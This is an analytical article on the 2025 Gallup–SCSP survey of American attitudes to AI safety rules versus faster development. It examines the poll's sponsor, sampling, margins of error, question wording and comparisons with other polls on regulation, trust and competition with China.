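# The 2025 Gallup–SCSP poll on AI safety rules and the speed of AI development

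## Who ran the survey and how it was done

In spring 2025, the polling company Gallup surveyed American adults about artificial intelligence in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit that focuses on technological competition, especially with China. The long survey covered trust in AI, its effects on jobs and businesses, its military uses and the American position relative to other countries. It also included a question on the trade-off between safety rules and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then develop more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development.

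### Gallup and SCSP

George Gallup founded the polling company in 1935. Today it publishes many of its surveys jointly with foundations and non-profits, as it did this one with SCSP. Gallup's *Press Releases* also lists the Walton Family Foundation as a partner for surveys on schools and the Lumina Foundation for surveys on college.

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, announced SCSP on October 5, 2021. It grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the President and Congress on AI and defense. Schmidt had chaired the commission, which finished its work that month, and much of its staff moved to SCSP. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. The commission's general counsel and chief of staff also joined SCSP, according to its staff biographies.

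SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) traces the idea for the project to a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. Kissinger endorsed the new project in the same announcement. The board consisted of Schmidt, two former senior Pentagon officials, a former deputy national security advisor and a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee.

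Schmidt provided the money. He was "committing his own money" to the effort, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, and SCSP described itself as a subsidiary of the Schmidt Innovation Fund, another private foundation. Schmidt also has commercial interests in technology. In a 2023 disclosure form for a U.S. House hearing, he listed his directorship of SCSP next to "numerous investments" and positions at companies such as SandboxAQ and Rebellion Defense.

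SCSP says its mission is to make recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness. It wants the country to "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030", which it describes on its website as a competition between the United States and China.

A partner with such a mission can influence which subjects a survey covers, how the questions are worded, and which results are published and featured most prominently. A good deal of this questionnaire dealt with foreign rivals, the military and American leadership in AI. The headline on the press release for the full report was "New SCSP-Gallup Report Finds Americans View AI as a National Priority", with no mention of safety rules. Gallup and SCSP call their arrangement a partnership, but that term doesn't specify who drafted which question.

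SCSP could push respondents toward one option only through the questions, because Gallup selects the sample and weights the answers to government population figures. The main result also seems to run against SCSP's interest, since an organization that wants the United States to win a technology race would, if anything, benefit more from a public that wanted speed. The usual suspicion that a sponsor paid for a convenient answer is therefore fairly weak for the trade-off question, but stronger for the items on whether America should lead. A lopsided question can also tilt answers unintentionally.

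### The sample and the Gallup Panel

*Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025) summarizes the full report for Candid, an organization that provides information about non-profits. It describes an online survey of 3,128 U.S. adults in April and May 2025, but does not give the exact dates or a margin of sampling error.

Both Gallup articles on the survey refer readers to a description of the Gallup Panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to answer Gallup's questions from time to time. Gallup started the panel in 2004 and puts its size at about 100,000 members. It recruits them by dialing random landline and cellphone numbers and by writing to random household addresses. People can join only if invited, and those invited by mail get an identification number that works only once. Gallup (2022) explains that selecting people at random prevents bots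 and people who take surveys for a living from signing themselves up. The panel is probability-based because Gallup controls the random selection and can therefore calculate each member's chance of having entered the panel.

Gallup usually divides its panel into demographic groups and draws a sample from each for a survey, taking more people from the groups that tend not to reply. Members receive around $5 for a typical survey.

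Gallup invites people to its panel at random, but it reports that only about 10% typically join and that about 40% of members typically respond to a 15-minute survey. At those rates, about 4 in 100 of the people Gallup originally approached would answer a given survey, before accounting for members who have since left the panel. Such a low rate is normal for this method. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC ran a poll from another probability-based panel in the same spring, and AP-NORC (2025) reported a cumulative response rate of 2.8%. People under 30, people without education beyond high school, and Black and Hispanic members leave the Gallup Panel at higher rates than others do.

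Gallup weights the responses to correct for imbalances in the sample. It starts with a base weight, which corrects for unequal chances of selection. It then uses a procedure called raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The population targets come from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. In a hypothetical example where young adults make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the respondents, each young respondent would count as 2 people and each older one as about 0.89.

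Weighting corrects an imbalance in age, but it can't correct for differences between young people who answer surveys and those who don't. Gallup's standard weighting variables also don't include party affiliation or use of AI, both of which are correlated with opinions about AI, although Gallup may make other adjustments for a particular study.

About 80,000 of the Gallup panel's 100,000 members can take a web survey, and Gallup normally reaches the rest by mail or telephone. Gallup warns that including offline people matters most when a topic may be "correlated with internet use", as AI surely is. If the 2025 survey ran only on the web, it missed adults who have little contact with chatbots and perhaps few opinions about them. It is hard to guess whether they would have favored safety rules more or less than everyone else, though more of them might have chosen "unsure". For comparison, 74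 of the 1,175 people in the AP-NORC poll answered by telephone.

### How an opt-in panel differs

Many polls about AI use opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, often after seeing an advertisement or through a customer list such as an airline loyalty program's. According to Jenny Marlar, director of survey research at Gallup, the basic problem is that nobody knows the chance that a given American will end up in such a panel, and the standard formula for sampling error requires that chance. Pollsters compensate with quotas and weighting. YouGov drew respondents for its August 2025 poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from its opt-in panel and weighted them by gender, age, race, education, past vote, party identification and voter registration. This corrects for politics more thoroughly than Gallup's standard weighting does.

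Adjusting the sample for age, education and party still assumes that people who volunteer for surveys think like similar people who do not. Marlar doubts this. In Gallup's experiments, opt-in respondents were more inclined to answer "yes" or agree with a statement, and much more likely to rush through or give inconsistent answers. She also writes that research has consistently found probability-based samples to be more accurate. Gallup has a stake in that conclusion because it owns a probability-based panel, but it has also used opt-in samples for some of its work for more than a decade.

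A gap of a few points between a Gallup result and an opt-in poll result may come from differences between the panels rather than a change of opinion. People's tendency to agree with statements probably biases answers to a trade-off question less than answers to a single statement, because a respondent who has to pick one of two opposed options cannot just say yes.

### How much chance could have moved the result

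If Gallup had happened to draw a different 3,128 people in the same weeks, the result would have come out slightly different. The margin of sampling error describes how far such results would usually spread. For a percentage from a weighted sample, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(deff × p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the result as a proportion (0.80 for 80%), and *n* is the number of respondents. The number 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, because 95% of values in a normal distribution lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. The design effect, *deff*, is the factor by which weighting and the sampling plan increase the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size.

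With no design effect (deff = 1), the margin of error for a result of 80% is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 3,128), which is about 0.014, or ±1.4 percentage points.

That is too optimistic, because weighting reduces precision. When some people's answers count double, the result depends more on those few people. A common approximation for the design effect is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In the invented example about young adults, it is 1.11, which means that correcting one imbalance increases the variance by 11%, and real surveys correct many imbalances at once.

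Two other surveys suggest a realistic size for the design effect. In late 2024, Gallup (2025) questioned 3,975 members of its panel about AI in a web study with the foundation Telescope, and reported a maximum margin of error of ±2.6 points. A simple random sample of that size would have had a maximum margin of about ±1.55 points. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives an implied design effect of 2.8. The same calculation for the AP-NORC poll, which had a margin of ±4.0 points, gives about 2.

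These values give the following margins for the 2025 sample of 3,128 respondents. The margins are estimates based on the sample size, not Gallup's official figure.

| Design effect | Simple random sample of equal precision | Margin at 80% | Margin at 9% | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3,128 | ±1.4 | ±1.0 | ±1.8 |
| 2.0 | 1,564 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 | ±2.5 |
| 2.8 | about 1,120 | ±2.3 | ±1.7 | ±2.9 |

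The bottom row is probably the best guess, since it is based on another Gallup Panel web survey about AI from a few months earlier. If it is right, the true figure for the trade-off question would be around 78% to 82%, and sampling error could not come close to explaining the 71-point gap between the two options. For a subgroup of 1,000 respondents, about a third of the sample, the same design effect would give a margin of error of roughly ±4 points at 80%, so differences of a few points between groups deserve little attention.

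These margins of error don't account for question wording. If a question makes one option sound more responsible than the other, it will do so for every sample Gallup might have drawn, and a larger sample only measures the tilted answer more precisely. Gallup warns alongside its published margins that wording and the practical difficulties of polling can add error and bias. For example, in the 2025 survey, Americans leaned against developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons when the question was plain, but a majority supported them when asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, a shift far larger than any margin in the table.

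### What Gallup and SCSP published

The main publication, the full report *Reward, Risk, and Regulation: American Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, came out in mid-September 2025. Gallup lists the press release between items dated September 10 and September 18, and Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) covered the survey as new on September 17. The first news from the survey therefore came about four months after the interviews and concerned America's place in the AI race.

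Gallup also published two shorter articles by Benedict Vigers and Justin Lall. The one on safety rules, which includes the 80% result, links to the full report, so it appeared at the same time or later. The other, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, covers expected attacks by foreign governments, autonomous weapons and military uses of AI. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported the article's findings as new polling on October 7, so the article dates from about the beginning of October.

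Gallup and SCSP repeated the survey for Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). They polled 3,152 adults on the web in June 2026, almost the same number as the year before.

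## The choice between safety rules and faster development

Gallup asked respondents which of two priorities the government should have, and attached a drawback to each. As Vigers and Lall report them, the options were:

- to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if this means developing AI capabilities more slowly
- to develop AI capabilities as quickly as possible, even if this means reducing rules for AI safety and data security

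In the poll, 80% of respondents chose safety rules, 9% chose faster development, and 11% were unsure. If all the unsure respondents had chosen faster development, the split would still have been 80% to 20% in favor of the rules.

Both options had a drawback, so the result is more informative than an answer to a plain question about whether AI needs rules. On the general question of rules, 97% of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. At most 3% rejected rules altogether, so at least two-thirds of the 9% who chose speed must have accepted some rules, though they wanted fewer.

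### Results by party

Majorities in all the main subgroups chose keeping the rules over faster development, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents. A nine-point gap between groups of this size would rarely arise by chance, so Democrats probably were somewhat more supportive of the rules.

The party figures do not quite fit the overall 80%. Since Republicans and independents gave the same answer, the total should depend only on *d*, the Democrats' share of the sample:

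total = 79 + 9 × d

The total would be 80% only if Democrats made up about 11% of the sample. If they made up a quarter, which is a low estimate for American adults, the total would be 81.25%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even if Gallup had rounded all three party figures up by half a point, the total would be 80.75%, which Gallup would have printed as 81%.

The most likely explanation is that some respondents stated no party and supported the rules less often. If they made up 5% of the sample, about 56% of them would have had to choose the rules to bring the total down to 80%, or up to about 76% if all the figures were rounded in the same direction. People who don't state a party may also be unsure about policy more often, which would be consistent with lower support for the rules.

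### Which rules would the government maintain?

The word "maintain" implies that rules already existed, but in spring 2025 the United States had no general federal law on AI safety. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 had required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, about three months before the interviews. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, offered companies a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to manage the risks of their own high-impact uses of AI.

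Older laws had already given the government data security rules to maintain. The Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that handled personal data carelessly or deceived customers about it, and separate laws protected health records, bank customers' information and data about young children. But the government had almost no AI safety rules that bound the companies building the most powerful models.

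Vigers and Lall point out that the poll did not cover which rules people wanted to maintain. Most respondents probably had no particular rule in mind and chose "maintain" because they liked the idea of having rules. The word "maintain" may have raised the 80% figure, because people tend to prefer leaving things as they are, and removing a protection sounds riskier than declining to introduce one. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to use "maintain" in the question for a random half of the sample and "introduce" for the other half.

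Another result from the same survey suggests that the wording of the speed option deterred some people. When Gallup asked about AI-related policies, 17% supported reducing regulation, according to Uchida, compared with 41% who supported workforce training. Since 9% chose the speed option, at least 8% of adults supported less regulation but did not choose the option that reduced rules for safety and data security.

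"Maintain" also left people who wanted stricter rules without an option of their own. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) found that 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and another 27% somewhat more. Both polls came about a year after Gallup's, and YouGov's question mentioned no downside to more regulation, so they can't show what Gallup's respondents would have said. But it would be surprising if most of the 80% had been content with the rules of spring 2025.

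### Two aims in one option

The phrase "AI safety and data security" made the question double-barreled, meaning that it joined two things and allowed only one answer. A respondent who worried only about stolen bank details would have chosen the same option as one who feared that people could lose control of AI. Data security is the more familiar worry, so mentioning it may have added support from people who would have been unsure about AI safety alone.

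Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) gives some idea of how popular AI safety and data security are separately. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, polled 2,036 Americans in August and September 2025 about a long list of possible guardrails. Protecting users' data privacy and protecting against hacking by AI each had 78% support, and human oversight of AI had 77%. These results suggest that AI safety is popular even when people are asked about it separately from data security.

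The evidence is weaker than it looks. The eight most popular guardrails on Fathom's list all scored 77% or 78%, even though they covered subjects as different as elections and schoolwork. Such similar scores suggest that many people approved of the whole list without weighing each item. Fathom also didn't mention drawbacks to any of the guardrails.

### Slower development as a cost

Respondents who chose the rules gave up only faster development, which many of them may not have wanted. In the same survey, 61% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and only 12% expected the opposite. For someone who fears for their job, slower development could be a second reason to choose the rules. Others would have seen slower development as a loss, since 62% expected AI to increase workplace productivity and 53% expected it to boost economic growth. Respondents who doubted that safety rules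 slow development much could also have chosen them without expecting to give up much.

The speed option, by contrast, was rather extreme: it called for development "as quickly as possible", even if that meant fewer rules. Someone who wanted fairly fast development under light but firm rules had no matching option and might well have chosen to keep the rules. The 80% therefore probably includes moderates as well as people who would welcome a drastic slowdown in AI development.

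More respondents might have chosen faster development if the trade-off question had named a more concrete downside of safety rules. Support for autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% when Gallup mentioned other nations developing them first, according to Vigers and Lall. The trade-off question did not mention competition from other nations.

These problems can't easily explain the low support for speed. Only about one adult in eleven wanted the government to reduce rules for AI safety and data security in order to speed up development. The results are much less clear about how strict the 80% who favored keeping the rules wanted them to be, or how much they would have sacrificed for them.

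### Trust in AI

Vigers and Lall link the preference for rules to low trust in AI. In the poll, 2% of adults fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions and 29% trusted it somewhat, while 40% distrusted it somewhat and 20% distrusted it fully. Trust was twice as common among people who use AI (46%) as among those who don't (23%), but 49% of users distrusted it.

YouGov got a similar result a year later from its opt-in panel, with 32% trusting AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions. Trust depended heavily on the task, as only 23% trusted AI to make ethical decisions but 47% trusted it to provide accurate information. Gallup's question therefore measures one kind of trust, in AI's fairness, which is not quite the same as trust in its safety or data security.

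Among the people who wanted to keep the rules, 30% trusted AI somewhat or fully. Among those who chose speed, 56% did. That looks like a big difference, but it gives the share of each camp that trusts AI. To see whether trust goes with a different choice, one has to turn the percentages around and find the share of trusting people who chose the rules:

0.80 × 0.30 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

Here 0.80 is the share of all adults who chose the rules, 0.30 is the share of those adults who trusted AI, and 0.31 is the share of all adults who trusted AI. The same calculation for the other groups gives the following estimates, which could be off by several points because the published percentages are rounded.

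| Respondents | Keep the rules | Speed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI somewhat or fully (31%) | 77% | 16% | 6% |
| Everyone else (69%) | 81% | 6% | 13% |

People who trusted AI were almost three times as likely to choose speed as those who did not, but more than three-quarters of them still wanted to keep the rules. Distrust therefore cannot account for much of the 80% support for the rules. Even if distrust did cause some of that support, and everyone who lacked trust gained it, overall support would fall only to about 77%.

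The data also don't show that distrust causes support for rules. Gallup measured both opinions at the same time, so wanting rules could instead lead to distrust. Someone who believes that the government lets AI companies do as they please may distrust AI for that reason. Something else could also produce both opinions. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a survey of American adults, found that concern about AI varied with experience of chatbots, general trust in science, demographic factors, and whether a person put precaution ahead of unrestricted innovation. A cautious person could distrust AI and want rules for it without either opinion causing the other.

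The same problem affects a more hopeful conclusion in the full Gallup–SCSP report, which infers from the higher trust among users that "greater adoption may build public confidence in AI technology over time". People who already trusted AI may have been more willing to use it. When Gallup repeated the survey in June 2026, AI use had increased significantly, while trust remained low and largely unchanged. This is only a weak test of the conclusion, because even if using AI made non-users as trusting as current users, a ten-point rise in the share of users would raise overall trust by only about two points, which could easily go undetected in a survey of this size.

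### Who should make the rules and who should test

Gallup also asked who should create the rules for private companies that develop AI, and who should test AI systems for safety before release.

| | Should create the rules | Should test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | – | 72% |
| The U.S. government | 54% | 48% |
| Companies working together | 53% | – |
| Each company for itself | 16% | 37% |

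The percentages add up to 123 for creating rules and 157 for testing, so both questions allowed multiple answers. Choosing the government did not mean rejecting the companies. At least 7% must have chosen both companies working together and the government, because 54% and 53% add up to 107%. For testing, at least 20% wanted both independent experts and the government to do it.

Few people wanted each company to make its own rules, but more than twice as many accepted companies testing their own systems. The difference seems reasonable, since a company can test its product and still submit it to someone else's tests. Slightly fewer people supported the government as a tester than as a rule-maker, perhaps because the list of testers included independent experts, who drew some of that support.

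The near tie between the government and companies working together disappeared in a later poll that made people choose between government-led and company-led safety standards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 62% of likely voters preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Part of the difference comes from the format, because people who would accept either arrangement can tick both on a list but have to pick the one they prefer in a forced choice.

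The format can't explain the whole difference, however. Anyone who prefers the government to the companies should have ticked the government on Gallup's list, so its support in a forced choice among the same people should be at most about 54%. The wording probably matters too, because "companies should work together to create a shared set of rules" sounds more cooperative than "company-led standards". Also, one poll covered adults and the other covered likely voters.

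Opinion of the industry may also have worsened since then. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of adults thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

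Support for outside testing is more consistent. Verasight found that 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. Gallup's figure was 72%, but its respondents picked from a list and could leave an item unticked without opposing it, while Verasight's respondents judged a single proposal.

Respondents to Fathom's poll also trusted independent experts most. Asked whom they trusted to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails, 56% trusted independent subject matter experts, 50% the technology companies developing AI, and 42% federal agencies. Only 35% trusted elected officials in Washington, a figure that Fathom's summary presents as trust in the federal government on AI. The poll described the experts in flattering terms, as including people "from groups representing the public interest". Fathom promotes independent organizations that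 would verify the safety of AI systems, so the result suits its own proposals.

Fathom's results by party show that people can want government rules without having much trust in the current government. In late summer 2025, with a Republican in the White House, 50% of Republicans trusted federal agencies to provide guardrails for AI, compared with 40% of Democrats and 33% of independents. But in Gallup's survey a few months earlier, under the same president, Democrats were the group most in favor of keeping AI safety rules.

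## Views on international competition and work with allies

Vigers and Lall report that 85% of people in the 2025 survey agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, and 79% said it was important for the U.S. to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. Even so, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

Since 79% of adults wanted an American lead and 80% chose the rules, at least 59% must have done both, if everyone answered both questions. These answers don't contradict each other, because Gallup asked about the lead and the rules separately and never asked anyone to give up one for the other.

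Some respondents may have thought that the United States could slow down a little and stay ahead, or that its rivals would slow down too. Others may have thought that AI that leaks data isn't very advanced. Many had probably never considered whether they wanted safety rules more than an American lead. Gallup's results don't distinguish between these groups, although they might answer very differently from one another if a pollster told them that the rules would cause America to lose its lead, as some later polls did.

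### Is America ahead?

Respondents were less sure about where the U.S. stood in AI development. In the Gallup survey, 12% said it was moving ahead of other countries, 34% said it was keeping pace, 22% said it was falling behind, and 32% were unsure. Vigers and Lall describe these answers as concern about America's standing, and almost twice as many respondents did say the country was falling behind as said it was moving ahead. But 46% thought it was at least keeping pace, about twice the share who thought it was falling behind.

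Semafor reported that only 15% of respondents were confident the U.S. would have the most advanced AI in a decade. It compared this with a 1965 Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space. The two results are only loosely comparable, because respondents in 1965 were judging the U.S. position at the time against one rival rather than predicting which country would lead the world in ten years.

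The two Gallup articles refer to "other countries", "other nations" and "foreign governments", and neither names China. Uchida also writes "other countries" in her summary of the full report, and Semafor mentions China only as background to the survey. Many respondents surely had China in mind, but the results can't be treated as opinions about China.

For those, a better source is Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which reports a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. Pew, a non-partisan research organization, asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. More people chose China than the United States (36% against 12%), while 18% thought the two were about equally advanced and 33% were not sure. More Republicans than Democrats put the U.S. ahead (17% against 9%, counting people who lean toward each party),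 but in both parties more people chose China than the U.S. Chatbot users were less often unsure than other people, but 36% of each group chose China.

Both surveys have a figure of 12% for American success, but the figures measure different things. Gallup's answer options describe how a country's position is changing, while Pew's describe where it stands now, and a country can be ahead while losing ground.

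Even questions about which country leads in AI can produce very different results. *People around the world see a winner on AI*, a June 2026 Politico article, covers a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Just over half of the Americans polled saw the U.S. as the dominant AI superpower, while people in 11 of the other countries, including Canada, France and the United Kingdom, saw China as the leader.

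Pew's respondents could say "equally advanced" or "not sure", which probably explains some but not all of the gap between 12% and more than half. For Pew's figure to reach half, about three-quarters of the people who gave those answers would have had to choose the United States, but those who did pick a country favored China by three to one. "Dominant superpower" may also make people think of rich companies and military strength, in which case someone could call the U.S. dominant and still believe that China has the better technology.

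### How much a lead matters to people

Pew also asked how important it was for the U.S. to be the world leader in developing AI. 43% called this extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Answers varied widely by age and party.

| Pew, June 2026 | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
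| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and older | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |

Men were also more likely than women to call American leadership extremely or very important (50% against 36%), as were graduates compared with people without a degree (50% against 39%). The party gap may partly reflect who was president. Donald Trump has said that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and some Democrats may have taken the question to be about his policy. Joe Biden also wanted to keep AI technology away from adversaries such as China, so a poll taken during his presidency might have shown a smaller gap.

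It would be easy to put Gallup's 79% from 2025 next to Pew's 43% from 2026 and conclude that Americans had lost interest in leading. That would be a mistake, because the 79% includes people who gave a weaker answer than "very important". Uchida gives the share who chose "very important" in Gallup's survey by age: 26% of those aged 18 to 29, 40% of those in their thirties, 55% of those aged 40 to 64, and 64% of those 65 and older. Since no age group exceeded 64%, at least 15% of all adults must have called a lead important in some milder way. Weighting the four groups by their approximate shares of the adult population (20%, 17%, 40% and 23%) gives an estimate for everyone:

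0.20 × 26 + 0.17 × 40 + 0.40 × 55 + 0.23 × 64 ≈ 49%

About half of adults called a lead very important. In Pew's survey, 77% called leadership at least somewhat important, which is the closest match to Gallup's 79%.

The two-point difference between 79% and 77% isn't a trend either. Gallup asked about having more advanced technology than other countries, and Pew asked about being the world's leader in developing it. Pew asked for a comparison with China immediately before the leadership question, so respondents had just been thinking about a specific rival, and many had just said it was ahead (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2026). Pew also offered five levels of importance, with "extremely" above "very". The 43% consists of 22% who chose "extremely" and 21% who chose "very", and some of the first group would presumably have chosen "very" if it had been the top answer. The questionnaire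 gives no earlier result for the same question.

Measuring a trend properly would require the same pollster to ask the same question again. Gallup repeated its survey with SCSP in the same month as Pew's poll, but Gallup's summary of the 2026 results covers AI use, trust, training and the economy and gives no new figures on competition.

The research organization RAND used yet another scale in a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, at about the time of Gallup's interviews. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that respondents rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of these respondents, 37% chose 10, 72% chose at least 6, and 85% chose at least the midpoint of 5. The share that could be described as considering U.S. leadership important therefore depends heavily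 on the cutoff.

RAND did name China when it asked respondents how much a Chinese lead in AI would worry them. On that question, 38% gave a 10 and 72% gave at least a 6, almost the same figures as for the importance of American leadership. People who knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important, after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were not clearly more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from a general sense of rivalry with China rather than fears about AI in particular. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. If RAND is right, adding China to a question about AI rules could change the answers of people who have no strong views about AI.

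RAND also concludes that the public sees winning the AI race as "a top national priority", but its ratings don't fully support this. RAND didn't ask respondents to rank priorities in these two questions, so someone could give a 10 to leadership in AI and also to safety, affordable housing and clean water.

### Developing AI with allies

Gallup also asked how the United States should develop its AI technology. The most popular choice, at 42%, was working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries. Another 19% preferred working with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% wanted the country to work independently. The remaining 25% chose none of the three, probably because most of them were unsure. Vigers and Lall write that a majority favors multilateral cooperation, which is true only if the two options involving allies are combined (61%).

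Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to choose the broad coalition (58% to 30%). Still, more Republicans chose the coalition than wanted to act alone (19%), and others preferred a small group of allies.

Since 79% of adults wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries and 61% wanted it to develop AI jointly with some of them, at least 40% must have wanted both. Many of these people probably understood "other countries" to mean rivals, or imagined a partnership with the United States as the senior member.

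The question was about developing AI with allies and didn't cover agreements with rivals, safety treaties or a joint decision to slow down. Respondents could have chosen the broad coalition because they thought allies would insist on high safety standards, or because they thought pooling money, chips and scientists would help the West develop AI faster. The 42% figure is therefore not evidence of support for an international safety treaty or for a race against China. As Vigers and Lall report them, the options also mentioned no drawbacks, such as having to share valuable technology or wait for partners to agree.

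### AI and national security

In their article on national security, Vigers and Lall report that 87% of adults thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the U.S. within the next two decades, with 43% calling it very likely and 44% somewhat likely. This belief was common across demographic groups. But twenty years is a long time, and an "attack" using AI could mean anything from a hacked power station to a swarm of drones, so people who gave the same answer could have been imagining very different events.

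Respondents were more divided over whether AI would make the country safer. On national security risks, 37% expected AI to make things better, 41% expected it to make them worse, 15% expected neither, and 8% didn't know. With the design effect of 2.8 estimated earlier, the margin of sampling error for the difference between the first two figures is about ±5 points, so the 4-point gap is too small to establish which group was larger. Adults under 40, women, Democrats and people who don't use AI were more pessimistic, while people aged 65 and older, men, Republicans and AI users were more optimistic. The more optimistic groups overlap heavily with those that attached most importance to an American lead in Pew's survey.

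More respondents expected AI to improve than to worsen the military's threat detection, intelligence analysis, and safe and efficient use of weapons. They were more divided about its effect on military strategy and personnel selection. Between 20% and 32% said they didn't know, depending on the area.

### Autonomous weapons and the conduct of other countries

In the survey's one direct test of how a rival's behavior affects opinion, Gallup asked whether the U.S. should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries, and then how people would feel if other nations developed them first.

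| U.S. development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| If other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Among those with an opinion, a nine-point majority against the weapons became a 21-point majority in favor once an enemy might have them. Opposition fell by a third, to 32%. A good many people, then, had objected to America starting an arms race, or to its having such weapons when nobody else did.

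Even if mentioning a rival in the trade-off question had produced a shift of the same size, 64% would still have supported the rules, down from 80%, and 23% would have supported speed, up from 9%.

There is no good reason to expect exactly that shift in opinion on safety rules, though. Opinion on the weapons was closely divided at the start, while respondents favored safety rules by 80% to 9%. The condition added to the weapons question also gave respondents a military threat and offered a matching weapon as the response. A country whose enemy has autonomous weapons may want its own to deter an attack. It gains no similar protection from dropping its safety rules because a rival has done so, unless the rules slow it down so much that it loses an important military or economic advantage. Respondents would have to believe that the rules would do this before the reasoning about weapons applied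 to them.

A foreign threat could make some rules more popular. A person who expects a hostile government to use AI against American banks and hospitals has good reason to want strict data security, one of the two kinds of rules that 80% of respondents wanted to keep.

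## Whether the preference holds when the cost is falling behind China

Gallup's respondents may have thought slower AI development would do little harm, whereas losing a technological lead to China could mean fewer jobs and a weaker military. If the 80% support for safety rules depended on the harm seeming small, support should be lower in polls that name a more serious harm.

### From slower progress to a Chinese lead

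Other pollsters got results close to Gallup's when slower progress was the only drawback. In September 2026, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% opposed it, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers a May 2025 Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to take their time with AI and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later, while 23% preferred quick development and accepted that it would bring mistakes. The 23% looks much higher than Gallup's 9% for speed, but Harris's figures add up to 100%, so they include no unsure respondents, who made up 11% of Gallup's poll. Harris also asked how companies should act, so people who dislike regulation could still choose the slow option.

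In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters about a harder tradeoff. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority, including majorities in each party, preferred stricter AI rules at home even if the rules made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, the firm mentioned China in its question, and a majority of 2,702 registered voters still wanted stricter rules, even if that meant potentially ceding America's lead in AI.

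Both Change Research questions were harder tests than Gallup's, because they offered stricter rules rather than just keeping existing ones. But Swartz gives no percentages, so a majority could be 51% or 75%. He also describes Republican opinion more cautiously in 2026, writing only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, which could mean Republican support had fallen below half.

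Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll that mentioned China differently, as a reason to choose speed. About 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks to the U.S., while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. As Balara describes it, the careful option didn't come with a warning that the U.S. would fall behind, so respondents could choose it and assume that America would stay ahead anyway. Choosing care also didn't mean choosing government rules. When Fox asked who should oversee AI, 28% picked the tech industry itself, more than picked state governments (26%) or Congress (24%).

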